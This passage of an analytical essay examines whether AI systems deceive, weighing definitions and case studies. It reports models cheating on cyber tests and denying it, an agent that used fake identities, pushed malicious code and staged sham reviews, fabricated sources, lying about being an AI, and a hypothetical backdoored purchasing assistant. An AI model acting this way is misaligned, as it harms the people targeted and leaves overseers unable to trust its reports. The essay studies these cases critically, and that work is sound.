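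Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the test also applies very widely. Even a thermostat passes, since it turns the heating off if something else has warmed the room. They consider it more appropriate to speak of intention the better a system fits the model of a rational agent. Dung's *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models* (2025) also allows for differences of degree. His minimum requirement is that a system can produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. Systems that meet this requirement differ in skilfulness, learning, inclination to deceive, explicitness and situational awareness. This is a useful way to compare systems, though someone who accepts the second premise will probably deny that a model has goals of its own.

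So the second premise is false of some systems if "intention" has the meaning Ward and colleagues give it, though it may be true if the word means something richer, such as a conscious purpose. The argument is valid only if "intention" has the same meaning in both premises, and it isn't obvious that deception requires the richer kind. Park and colleagues appeal to functionalism, the view that a state counts as a belief or desire because of the role it plays, whatever the system is made of. On that view a machine could have intentions without being conscious. Some philosophers also require internal representations of the right kind, and whether language models have those is an open question.

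### What ordinary people say

People without a theory of intention seem ready to say that a robot can lie. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, gave 333 people in the United States a story about Ken, a hotel receptionist. A guest asks to see the manager. Ken thinks she is in her office and doesn't want visitors, so he says she is not in the hotel. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, others that he was an advanced robot. When the manager was in her office, 92% said Ken had lied, whether he was a human or a robot.

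In another version the manager had slipped out, so Ken's statement was accidentally true. In that case, 75% said that the human had lied and 64% that the robot had, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants blamed the robot about as much as the human. In every version, roughly three quarters or more said that Ken intended to deceive the guest. When the statement was false, about ten percentage points more said that he lied than said that he intended to deceive, so a few people may not regard that intention as necessary for lying.

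The story told participants what Ken "knows" and "thinks", even when Ken was a robot. Kneer therefore found that people will call a robot a liar once they have accepted that it has thoughts. This does not show whether they would credit a real chatbot with thoughts.

Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* describes a later study of 498 people that covered other kinds of robot deception. Each participant read about a robot that lied about the outside world, hid an ability or pretended to have one it lacked. Participants rated the hidden ability as the most deceptive. Cyprus Mail's *If robots could lie would we be okay with it* (2024) reports that they recognised all three as deceptive, though 58% thought the lie about the outside world was justified. A robot's designers may be the ones who hide its abilities, so people who call the robot deceptive aren't necessarily crediting it with an intention.

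### Misleading as a side effect

A definition of deception based on foresight rather than intention could count ordinary answers as deceptive. Under such a definition, a system would deceive whenever it gave people information that it could predict would mislead them, and a highly capable model could predict many misunderstandings. For example, if someone asks at what temperature water boils, the model may answer 100°C, and some readers will wrongly conclude that this is also true on a high mountain. A longer answer could correct that mistake, but some readers would misunderstand the longer answer too.

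Almost anything one says will mislead somebody on some point. If an output counted as deceptive whenever the model could foresee such an effect, nearly every output of a model with good enough foresight would be deceptive. Counting only outputs that mislead people about everything would be too narrow, since no output would qualify. If only the effects that the model actually predicted counted, a model could escape the definition by avoiding such predictions.

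Park and colleagues' definition partly shares this problem. A chatbot trained towards short, popular answers will simplify, and so will systematically cause false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Chen and colleagues' definition handles this case better because it requires the action that benefits the signaller to be based on the false belief. A user who approves of the answer about boiling water probably does so because it is short and clear, not because of his mistake about mountains.

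Ward and colleagues' test gives the same result. Like Alice's car, the mistake about mountains was a foreseeable effect that gave no reason for the action. The test also distinguishes between the two teachers. If the students were certain to get the wrong idea about electrons anyway, the teacher who wanted them to fail would have no reason to mislead them, while the other would have as much reason as before to offer her rough picture. Flattery is harder to classify, but the man's approval probably depends partly on his believing the praise, which makes his false belief more than a side effect.

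The over-breadth objection therefore supports a weaker version of the first premise. In this version, deception requires that the false belief help to explain the behaviour, whether or not we call that an intention. Some serious harms then fall outside the definition. For example, a model might endanger patients without deceiving them if it gave a short answer about drug doses that it could predict some of them would misread. It seems better to call that answer unsafe than to widen "deception" to cover every answer that a model can predict someone will misread.

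### Playing the part of a deceiver

Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot that behaves like a deceiver is playing a role. The text that starts a conversation describes a character, usually a helpful assistant, and the model continues the conversation as that character might. If the conversation suggests a different character, the model may shift to playing that one. On this view, the character can have intentions, as a character in a play can, but the model has none.

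Shanahan and colleagues think that a model doesn't commit itself to a single character, and they illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, fails to guess it and asks for the answer. If the person has the chatbot regenerate the answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier replies. The chatbot had not settled on an object at the start, though a version that kept hidden notes could do so.

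On the role-play view, we can still distinguish a model playing a liar from one playing an honest character who is wrong. A model that is making things up will give very different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup may consistently name France as the reigning champions, because it is playing a truthful character with old information. A model playing a deceiver may be just as consistent with one listener, but it has to change its story to fit what each listener knows.

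Suppose someone has prompted a model to sell cars for more than they are worth. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. A competent dishonest seller would lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. An investigator could pose as each buyer in turn and check whether the model does the same. This test depends only on what the model says, so even people who reject literal talk of machine intentions can use it to look for strategic deception.

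Shanahan and colleagues write mainly about models before training by reward, and say it is unclear how far such training affects the comparison. This is a large qualification, because the assistants people use today have had a great deal of this training. Shanahan and colleagues also concede that learning the agent was only playing a role would be "little consolation" to someone who had sent real money to a real account. Park and colleagues reply that their claim still holds when stated in terms of roles, because AI systems can learn to adopt deceptive roles, sometimes unexpectedly.

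A false statement made in role-play is less likely to be deceptive when the audience knows about the role-play. An actor who plays a swindler on stage deceives nobody, but a swindler who poses as a bank inspector at someone's front door is deceptive because the victim doesn't know he is playing a role. Smith and colleagues describe a test prompt that cast a model as a secret agent guarding classified documents, with the President asking whether there had been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave him a false assurance, but it also described the agent snapping to attention and his unwavering gaze. The test would score the answer as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone, since it seems to have treated the prompt as a fiction-writing exercise. The client who read the supplier form had no comparable sign that the model was playing a role.

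Shkolnikov raises a different point about roles, concerning the source of the deceptive strategy. If a person reads out a misleading script, the listener may be deceived, but the strategy came from whoever wrote the script. A model may similarly take its strategy from a prompt or from its training text. That is a good reason not to say that the model invented deception for itself, but a weaker reason to say that no deception took place, since a person who learns how to commit fraud from a manual and then does so has still committed fraud.

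### What a model would have to believe

Tests of honesty usually compare a model's statements with its beliefs, so the tester needs a way to identify those beliefs. The obvious method is to ask the model the same question twice, first in a neutral setting and then in one that gives it a reason to lie. If the answers differ, the tester calls the second one dishonest, which assumes that the model's belief was the same both times.

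Smith and colleagues found reason to doubt that assumption when they told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different AI model. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. By contrast, when Gemini was playing characters like the secret agent, telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself correctly again. Smith and colleagues suggest that telling Gemini it was Qwen changed what it believed about itself. If so, Gemini was wrong but honest when it said it was Qwen. They think it unlikely that Gemini was merely obeying its instructions, because telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

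A model's later report of what it was thinking is weak evidence too. Shkolnikov imagines asking a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and reveal it several turns later. If the model then says 7, it may not have chosen 7 earlier, just as the chatbot in twenty questions may not have had an object in mind. If it had earlier denied that the number was odd, it would have contradicted itself, but it may not have lied, because it may not have chosen a number yet.

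A language model can also give a false answer by chance, even when it scores the true answer higher. The model gives each possible next word a score, and the program often picks among the words at random, with better odds for higher scores. If the true answer has a 90% chance and a false one 10%, the model will give the false answer about one time in ten. Shkolnikov therefore recommends checking which answer scores higher.

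Even a higher score for the false answer doesn't show deception, since the model may just be inaccurate. Shkolnikov proposes comparing two falsehoods about the inside trade. Denying a trade that took place protects the gains, while admitting to a trade that never happened does not. If the false answer scores higher mainly when it protects the gains, that is evidence that the advantage of misleading the user affects the model's answer.

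Smith and colleagues use a practical account of belief from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as having that belief. The account works well for animals because we know roughly what they want. If a hungry dog ignores a bowl, we can guess that it thinks the bowl is empty. With a language model we are unsure of both the beliefs and the goals, so many combinations of the two could explain the same answer. A chatbot also does little except talk, which leaves few actions to compare with its words.

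Examining a model's internal workings might help detect deception, but *A problem to solve before building a deception detector* argues that even much better tools for doing this would not be enough to build a reliable detector. Researchers would still need to know how the variables they found relate to states such as believing something or intending to deceive.

Agents give testers more evidence, because their actions can contradict their words. Suppose the supplier-form agent's log shows that it searched the firm's files for a customer reference, found none and then made one up, but that in other runs, where the files contained a reference, it copied the real one. Its behaviour would then depend on whether a real reference existed. On Sahbane and colleagues' account, that is good evidence that the agent believed there was none when it made one up.

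## Evidence of AI systems deceiving without being told to

The supplier-form agent is fictional, so its log can contain whatever the argument needs. Real cases are messier. A real case is good evidence of deception by an AI system if it passes three tests:

1. Nobody instructed the system to deceive.
2. The false belief served the system's task.
3. The system had the truth available.

Each test rules out another explanation for apparent deception. If someone told the system to lie, it was that person's tool, like a fraudster's chatbot on a dating site. If causing the false belief didn't help the system do its task, the belief was probably a side effect. If the system had no access to the truth, it may just have been wrong.

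### CICERO

Diplomacy is a board game in which players make and break alliances to conquer the map. In 2022 Meta presented CICERO, an AI system that negotiated with human players in written messages and beat experts. Nobody told CICERO to lie. Meta's researchers wanted it to be "largely honest and helpful", so they trained it on a "truthful" subset of their data and trained it to send messages that matched the moves it expected to make.

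Park and colleagues examined transcripts of CICERO's games for *AI Deception*. In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to help England if another player moved into those waters. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that the attack could go ahead. The false promise clearly served the task, because a trusting England had less reason to guard against France. CICERO won that game with more than twice the territory of the runner-up.

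The order of the messages matters for whether CICERO had the truth available when it made a promise. It made the North Sea promise to protect England after it had already agreed to attack. In another betrayal in the same game, CICERO agreed with England to keep an area free of troops and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. CICERO broke that promise, but it may have made it honestly and changed its plan later.

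CICERO's most quotable falsehood is weaker evidence. After its servers went down for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and CICERO replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The reply was false, but CICERO may have had no record of the outage, and a program trained on human players' messages might produce such an excuse whether or not it helped in the game. Park and colleagues write only that the lie "may have helped" by making CICERO seem human.

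AI systems have deceived opponents in games that reward deception, which is unsurprising. Pluribus, a poker program, bluffed human players into folding, and AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II, sent troops to places it didn't intend to attack. People who play Diplomacy also expect some lies. CICERO, a Diplomacy program, is more interesting because honesty was an explicit goal of its training, yet the training didn't make it reliably honest.

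### Cheating on cyber tests

Most tasks people give to general-purpose models don't reward lying so openly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, looked for rule-breaking in one set of such tasks and published the results in July 2026. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside a task's scope, or breaking its explicit rules, to reach the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit.

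In each test, a model had to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated environment. The task required hacking within set limits, and nobody prompted the model to cheat. Another language model read the record of each run, including the tested model's written reasoning, and marked any cheating. AISI adjusted this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples that people had found by hand. The monitor may have missed some cases, so AISI treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds.

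All five models cheated in some of their runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Common methods were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and concluded that the details of each model's training matter a great deal.

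AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. Most "would not admit they had done anything wrong", according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, but models often acknowledged the action and called it permitted. AISI says this may reflect a genuine misunderstanding of the rules. It found that models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

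The models' written reasoning was not a reliable guide to their actions either. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of its cases. In some other cases, the reasoning included the question of whether a step would be cheating, and the model then took that step.

A model can cheat without deceiving, and AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying deceptive intent. An evaluator may wrongly conclude that a model which looked up the flag had the skill to find it. But the flag is correct however the model got it, so the evaluator's mistake didn't help the model get it. The mistake is a side effect, like the destruction of Alice's car in the garage fire.

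A false denial afterwards is more plausibly deception, because nobody asked for it and the model can usually consult the record of its own actions. There is still no evidence that the denial served a purpose. Researchers could test for one much as they might with the supplier-form agent, by telling the model in only half of the interviews that an admission will cancel its score and checking whether it denies more often in that half.

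### The incident of July 2026

A few days after these results came out, AISI had a much more serious case while comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs between 25 and 28 July, targeting real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in nine of 43 runs.

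In the worst run, Mythos 5 found a public open-source project, apparently mistook it for part of the challenge, and proposed a code change that contained malware. The agent researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press them to accept the change. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical report on some of what followed. When a member of the public warned that the change contained malware, the agent's account denied it. A second account controlled by the agent then posted a favourable review. According to a summary of its reasoning, the agent would delay this post "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The first account thanked the second for its "independent verification".

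The agent also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The attempt failed because a human maintainer refused the code. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

According to AISI, the agent did all this to complete its task, and several things contributed. The task was hard, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The faulty prompt doesn't explain every case, because in some runs the agent went out of bounds even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the models differed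 from the versions the public gets. It had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened.

The case does well on the three tests. AISI writes that the agent "was never instructed to deceive", though AISI hadn't told it not to deceive people either. AISI had assumed that models with safety training didn't need that instruction.

The evidence that the false belief served the task is unusually direct. A favourable review might have reassured the maintainer only if it seemed to come from someone other than the code's author. Delaying the post makes sense only as a way of hiding the connection between the two accounts. The agent had written the code and ran both accounts, so it had the information to know that the review was not independent. Anthropic had good reason to prefer a milder phrase, but it called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic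 Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

### Whether the agent took its target for a real person

AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. At times its output described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Even if the agent mistook the maintainer for a character, it could still have deceived the maintainer, because it was not mistaken about who had written the review. Similarly, a trainee spy who gives a false name to a passer-by, believing him to be an instructor playing a part, has still deceived the passer-by, though we would blame the trainee less.

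A model that lies only to fictional characters gives little reason to worry about how it will behave elsewhere, provided it can tell who is fictional. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet access to test whether Mythos 5 could tell.

An agent on a long task periodically condenses its history into a summary and continues from that. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 proposed the malicious code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model carry on or asked it about the maintainer. Once they had inserted about four pieces, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when they let it carry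 on, it attacked in every replay they observed, even with all 16 insertions. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 replays.

Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between answers and actions in just three models, all made by Anthropic.

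When Mythos 5 did claim that the maintainer was simulated, its reasons were often bad. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 produced more of them than any other model in the comparison, including less capable ones from Anthropic. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model seems to have interpreted the evidence to fit the conclusion that let it continue its task.

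It is hard to establish that Mythos 5 knew the maintainer was real when it attacked him because, as Smith and colleagues pointed out, a model asked the same thing in two settings may believe different things in each. A direct question about harm also raises the subject, which the task often didn't. Explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model. In many runs, then, the model may never have considered whether anyone would be hurt, which would make its behavior reckless but not a lie.

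The bad justifications could still mislead the people overseeing a model. Järviniemi and colleagues point to a separate incident at Anthropic, where the company's after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. There is no good evidence that the model wrote the reasoning to mislead anyone, so this effect passes the first test but not the second.

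### Two readings of the incident

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, sees the incident as an example of an old machine-learning problem, in which systems find shortcuts that technically achieve a goal but defeat its purpose. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. She thinks talk of an AI "going rogue" risks obscuring the human decisions that made the incident possible. She is more immediately worried about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to do harm.

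Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming, where a model appears to comply but covertly pursues an aim its developer doesn't share. He was struck that agents from several developers had repeatedly used methods nobody had authorised. Developers stand to gain billions from preventing this, he said, "and they still can't do it". He added that the science is too immature to show whether such behaviour is inevitable.

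Mitchell's reading accounts for a good deal. Tricking people is a familiar part of hacking, and AISI had neither forbidden it nor closed the route to the internet. But if the request to hack were the main cause, models that receive the same request should behave alike, and they don't. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target and a history of failed attempts. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

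| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

These are rates of attempted attack, not of lying, but they show that something about the models matters as well as the request.

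The same figures are also awkward for Hobbhahn, because Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 have almost stopped the behaviour, which could mean that Anthropic did train it out. But OpenAI's rates rose from one model to the next, and even GPT-5.5's rate of zero isn't very reassuring, because the main reason the model gave for stopping was that the attack looked impractical. OpenAI's own assessment also supports Hobbhahn's claim about the state of the field. In September 2026, the company wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

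The two readings are compatible. People created the conditions for the incident, as Mitchell says, but Hobbhahn is also right that a safely trained model would not have responded to them by inventing a reviewer.

### Fabricated sources and hidden cheating

On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its own models, along with a statement and a new framework for disclosing such incidents. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes cases from training or evaluation in which models tried to conceal mistakes, fabricate data or act without permission. One model created files and tried to upload them to the internet solely to cite them as sources, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI shares new cases of 'concerning behaviour' in its AI*.

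That last case differs from the invented citations that chatbots produce by guessing. A model can make up a reference while writing a sentence, with no sign that it has anything better to offer. Uploading a file takes extra steps, which are worth taking only if they make the citation look like independent support. The model had also created the file, so the truth about its origin was available. If nobody had told the model to manufacture its sources, this attempt passes all three tests, whether or not any reader believed the citation.

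Fabricated data is harder to judge. A made-up measurement could be a hallucination unless the model already had the real figure or had tried and failed to get one. Concealing a mistake is usually stronger evidence, because a system can hardly hide an error on purpose without some record of having made it. However, OpenAI selected these cases, and six are too few to show how common the behaviour is.

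Some new models may at least be cheating less. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) cites a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less often on complex tasks.

Less cheating doesn't necessarily mean less deception. An agent asked to repair a program might instead delete the check that the program keeps failing. If it reports the deletion, it has cheated openly, but if it says it repaired the program, it has probably deceived its user as well. Two models could cheat equally often but differ widely in how often they hide it, and users would have good reason to care more about the hiding.

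### Doubts about the evidence

Much of this evidence consists of striking episodes. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI warned about relying on such episodes, a year before the institute had one itself. They compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Nim seemed to sign sentences, but Herbert Terrace, the psychologist who led the project, studied the recordings and found that Nim was largely imitating his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues argued that the ape researchers had attributed human traits too readily, relied on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. They urged researchers on scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

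The complaint about anecdotes applies to CICERO's transcripts and OpenAI's six reports. It applies less to the replays of the July incident, in which Järviniemi and colleagues changed the information in the summary and compared the results. But their experiment tested the attack rather than the lying. A controlled test of the lying would vary how willing the maintainer is to accept the code. If the agent invents reviewers when he hesitates but not when he is about to approve, that would be much better evidence that it invents them to change his mind. In the original run, the false review followed a public warning, which fits this explanation but is only one observation.

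Researchers also risk reading human traits into the machine. The term "motivated reasoning" comes from human psychology, and Järviniemi and colleagues admit that the motivations behind it are difficult to analyse. The three tests partly guard against this risk, because one can check who wrote an instruction or which account posted a review without judging the model's motives. One run was enough to show that an agent could invent a colleague to vouch for its code, but single cases can't establish how often agents do such things.

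Finding out whether a model tends to deceive without being told to takes repeated testing, and models increasingly recognise tests. AISI describes evaluations for misalignment as "still nascent" and much harder than tests of capability. They measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice, rather than what it can do, and a model that recognises the test may behave differently.

The resulting error can make a model look either worse or better than it would in real use. A model that treats its surroundings as a simulation may misbehave more, because nothing seems to be at stake. In 89% of runs across Järviniemi and colleagues' 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated, which was true. Its 32% attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack in real use. A model that suspects someone is checking its conduct may instead behave better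 than usual. Mythos 5 mentioned that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, while the later Anthropic models, which behaved better, mentioned it much more often.

This is why nobody can yet say how much of Anthropic's improvement is real. AISI does not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause. The same doubt applies to any training that appears to make models less covert, if the evidence comes from tests that the models can recognise.

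Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence even when the model states in its reasoning that it is in a simulation. That seems right, given that Mythos 5 made the same claim about a real maintainer. Good conduct is harder to interpret, because a model that behaves honestly in a test it has recognised may be honest in general or only when it suspects that someone is checking.

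## Cases where person and system share the deception

In many cases, both the person and the system contribute to the deception. These cases fall between the fraudster's cloned-voice deception, which he planned entirely, and the false reference, which the office manager did not plan at all. When the fraudster used a chatbot on the dating site, for example, he ordered the deception and the chatbot made up the stories. The cases below begin with a person who specifies the lie and end with people who choose only a reward or a design.

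### A chatbot told to deny being an AI

Suppose a furniture shop names its assistant Jane and instructs it never to admit that it is an AI. A customer asks whether he is talking to a person, and the assistant says yes.

*Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge et al., 2026) tested how readily models follow such an instruction. Six models were each asked 20 versions of the question under 35 system prompts, ten times per combination, for a total of 7,000 text answers per model. Another model sorted the answers into explicit disclosures, ambiguous replies and denials, and only the first group counted as disclosure.

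Under an ordinary prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant", most of the six models nearly always disclosed that they were AI. When they were instructed not to, all six disclosed it in fewer than 1.5% of their text answers. Adding an instruction to always disclose when asked helped only a little, and the rate stayed below 25%. The tests covered single exchanges in English, and the models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3, are now old.

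The shop wanted the customer to believe Jane was human and chose to mislead him, so this is deception by use of AI, even though the model generated the wording. The shop would be responsible for it, partly because EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI.

A developer could prevent the lie by training the model to disclose when asked, regardless of the system prompt. Gausen and colleagues favour this because a deployer can omit an on-screen label, and a phone call has no screen to put one on. They argue that a deployer acting alone cannot remove this safeguard. That seems too strong for models that anyone can download, because a deployer could retrain one. The safeguard also doesn't help customers who don't think to ask.

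Some of the other prompts gave the model a human character without telling it to hide anything. One described it only as a 20-year-old woman called Jane. Under such prompts, disclosure fell from nearly 100% to under 50% for most of the text models, though some of the failures were evasive replies rather than lies. A shop that wanted only a friendly persona could therefore end up with an assistant that conceals what it is. In that case it isn't obvious that the shop chose to mislead anyone, since it may never have considered what Jane would say if a customer asked. A man who writes the same prompt for his own companion app isn't deceived, because he knows he is talking to an AI.

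Gausen and colleagues would let a persona answer yes to "Are you a woman?" or "Are you my girlfriend?", which they treat as questions about a role, but not to "Are you a human?" This rule suits the companion app but works less well on the telephone, where a caller who hears that Jane is a woman will naturally conclude that she is human. Mary misled John in the same way, with a true remark about her former boyfriend's illness.

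### Deception planted in training

A person can also put the deceptive behaviour into the model itself, where the deployer won't see it. Suppose a contractor trains a hospital's purchasing assistant to compare suppliers accurately except on very large orders, when it overstates the prices of one company's rivals. The hospital tests it on small orders, finds nothing wrong and starts to rely on it.

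The contractor is the deceiver, and the hospital is his victim even though it deployed the system. But to the hospital's staff, the assistant would look like a system that deceives on its own, because nobody there asked for false prices, the false prices consistently steer orders to one supplier, and the assistant has access to the true ones. If the staff considered only their own instructions, the assistant would pass the same three tests as the July incident. The test of whether anybody told the system to deceive therefore has to cover the people who trained it as well as the people who use it.

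The classification therefore depends on the model's history, which its answers may not reveal. A model could learn the same behavior by accident, for instance if its training rewarded completed orders and one supplier happened to complete more of them. The hospital would want to stop using the assistant in either case, but there would be a culprit to look for only if the training was deliberate. Testing the assistant on more orders might expose the false prices if one of the orders was large enough. Finding out who trained it, and on what, would better protect the hospital from the contractor.

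### A goal with the means left open

People often ask for a result and leave the method to whoever does the work. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied whether giving machines such instructions makes cheating easier. Participants in the United States saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which earned 35 cents if reported honestly. A report of ten sixes earned 60 cents.

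In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reports to a simple program in one of three ways. The second study had 801 participants and gave those in the delegation groups the option of reporting for themselves. About half delegated, and the figures for those groups cover only the people who did:

| How participants reported | Study 1 participants | Study 2 participants | Share who were honest |
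|---|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 152 | 205 | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | 142 | 104 | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | 150 | 103 | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | 153 | 99 | about 15% |

The researchers knew the true rolls, so these studies measured willingness to cheat and not success at fooling anyone.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by deniability. Someone who turns a dial towards profit gets false reports without having to state one. That is probably part of the reason, but only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest. People who set it at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time, which is close to the actual result. The main findings held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead of these categories, though random settings would also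 have raised the reported rolls. The researchers had not expected honesty to fall to 75% among people who wrote rules, and deniability doesn't explain that drop, since these people had to specify every false number.

Still, anyone who understood the dial and turned it all the way to profit chose to misreport. The rolls had already happened, so there was no honest way to get more than 35 cents. Choosing "Maximize profit" was therefore almost as clear a request for false reports as a written rule would have been. The office manager's instruction was different, because she could assume that the agent would get the form approved honestly.

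In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear sign that people asked for more cheating from machines than from humans. The machine agents were much more likely to comply. When told to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 did so 79% of the time. Across this task and another about declaring income for tax, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of such instructions, although refusing cost them money.

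A human who receives a dishonest instruction can thus act as a second check by choosing not to mislead, which these models rarely did. Even with general reminders about honesty, three of the four models mostly complied with dishonest instructions. The most effective remedy was a flat prohibition on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the participant's own instruction, but a company could hardly write such a prohibition for every task. Köbis and colleagues also recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance of what the machine will do.

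### GPT-4 and the hired worker

The best-known lie by a model left to choose its own methods comes from a test of an early version of GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether he was talking to a robot, the model reasoned in writing that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It told him that it had a vision impairment.

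OpenAI left out much of the help the model had received. ARC Evals, which ran the test, gives a fuller account in *The TaskRabbit example*. The team had told the model to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service, and had given it a TaskRabbit login, $250 and the fake name Mary Brown. The worker opened the account. When the model tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and proposed delegating it to a copy of itself. A researcher replaced that step with a hint that the model couldn't solve CAPTCHAs but the worker could.

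The model then went back to the worker, who solved one puzzle and asked his question when a second appeared. So the hint covered whom to ask for help, but not what the model should say about itself. The published record contains no instruction to lie or to hide that the model is an AI, but ARC Evals withheld the exact wording of its prompts, so outsiders cannot completely rule one out.

The model composed the lie, but people also contributed to the deception. The worker already believed he was dealing with someone called Mary, because the evaluators had provided that name. The model had no working browser, so a researcher carried out its commands by hand. The researcher typed its messages to the worker and could have refused to send the lie. The excuse also had some basis, because the model had been told in its prompt that it could not process images.

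The lie also achieved less than people often suppose. The worker had already opened the account and solved one puzzle before he asked whether he was talking to a robot. He solved the second after the lie, but by then the CAPTCHA had expired. *AI Deception*, by Park and colleagues, nevertheless summarises the case as GPT-4 tricking a real person into doing the task.

The case still passes the three tests reasonably well. The model had the truth available and, in its reasoning, described the excuse as a way to avoid revealing it. The model could also have completed the task honestly, since a worker earning $20 might well help a robot. In that respect the case is closer to the supplier form than to the dial. ARC Evals was responsible for the test and could have prevented the lie by telling the model to be truthful about being an AI.

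### Training for sales, votes and attention

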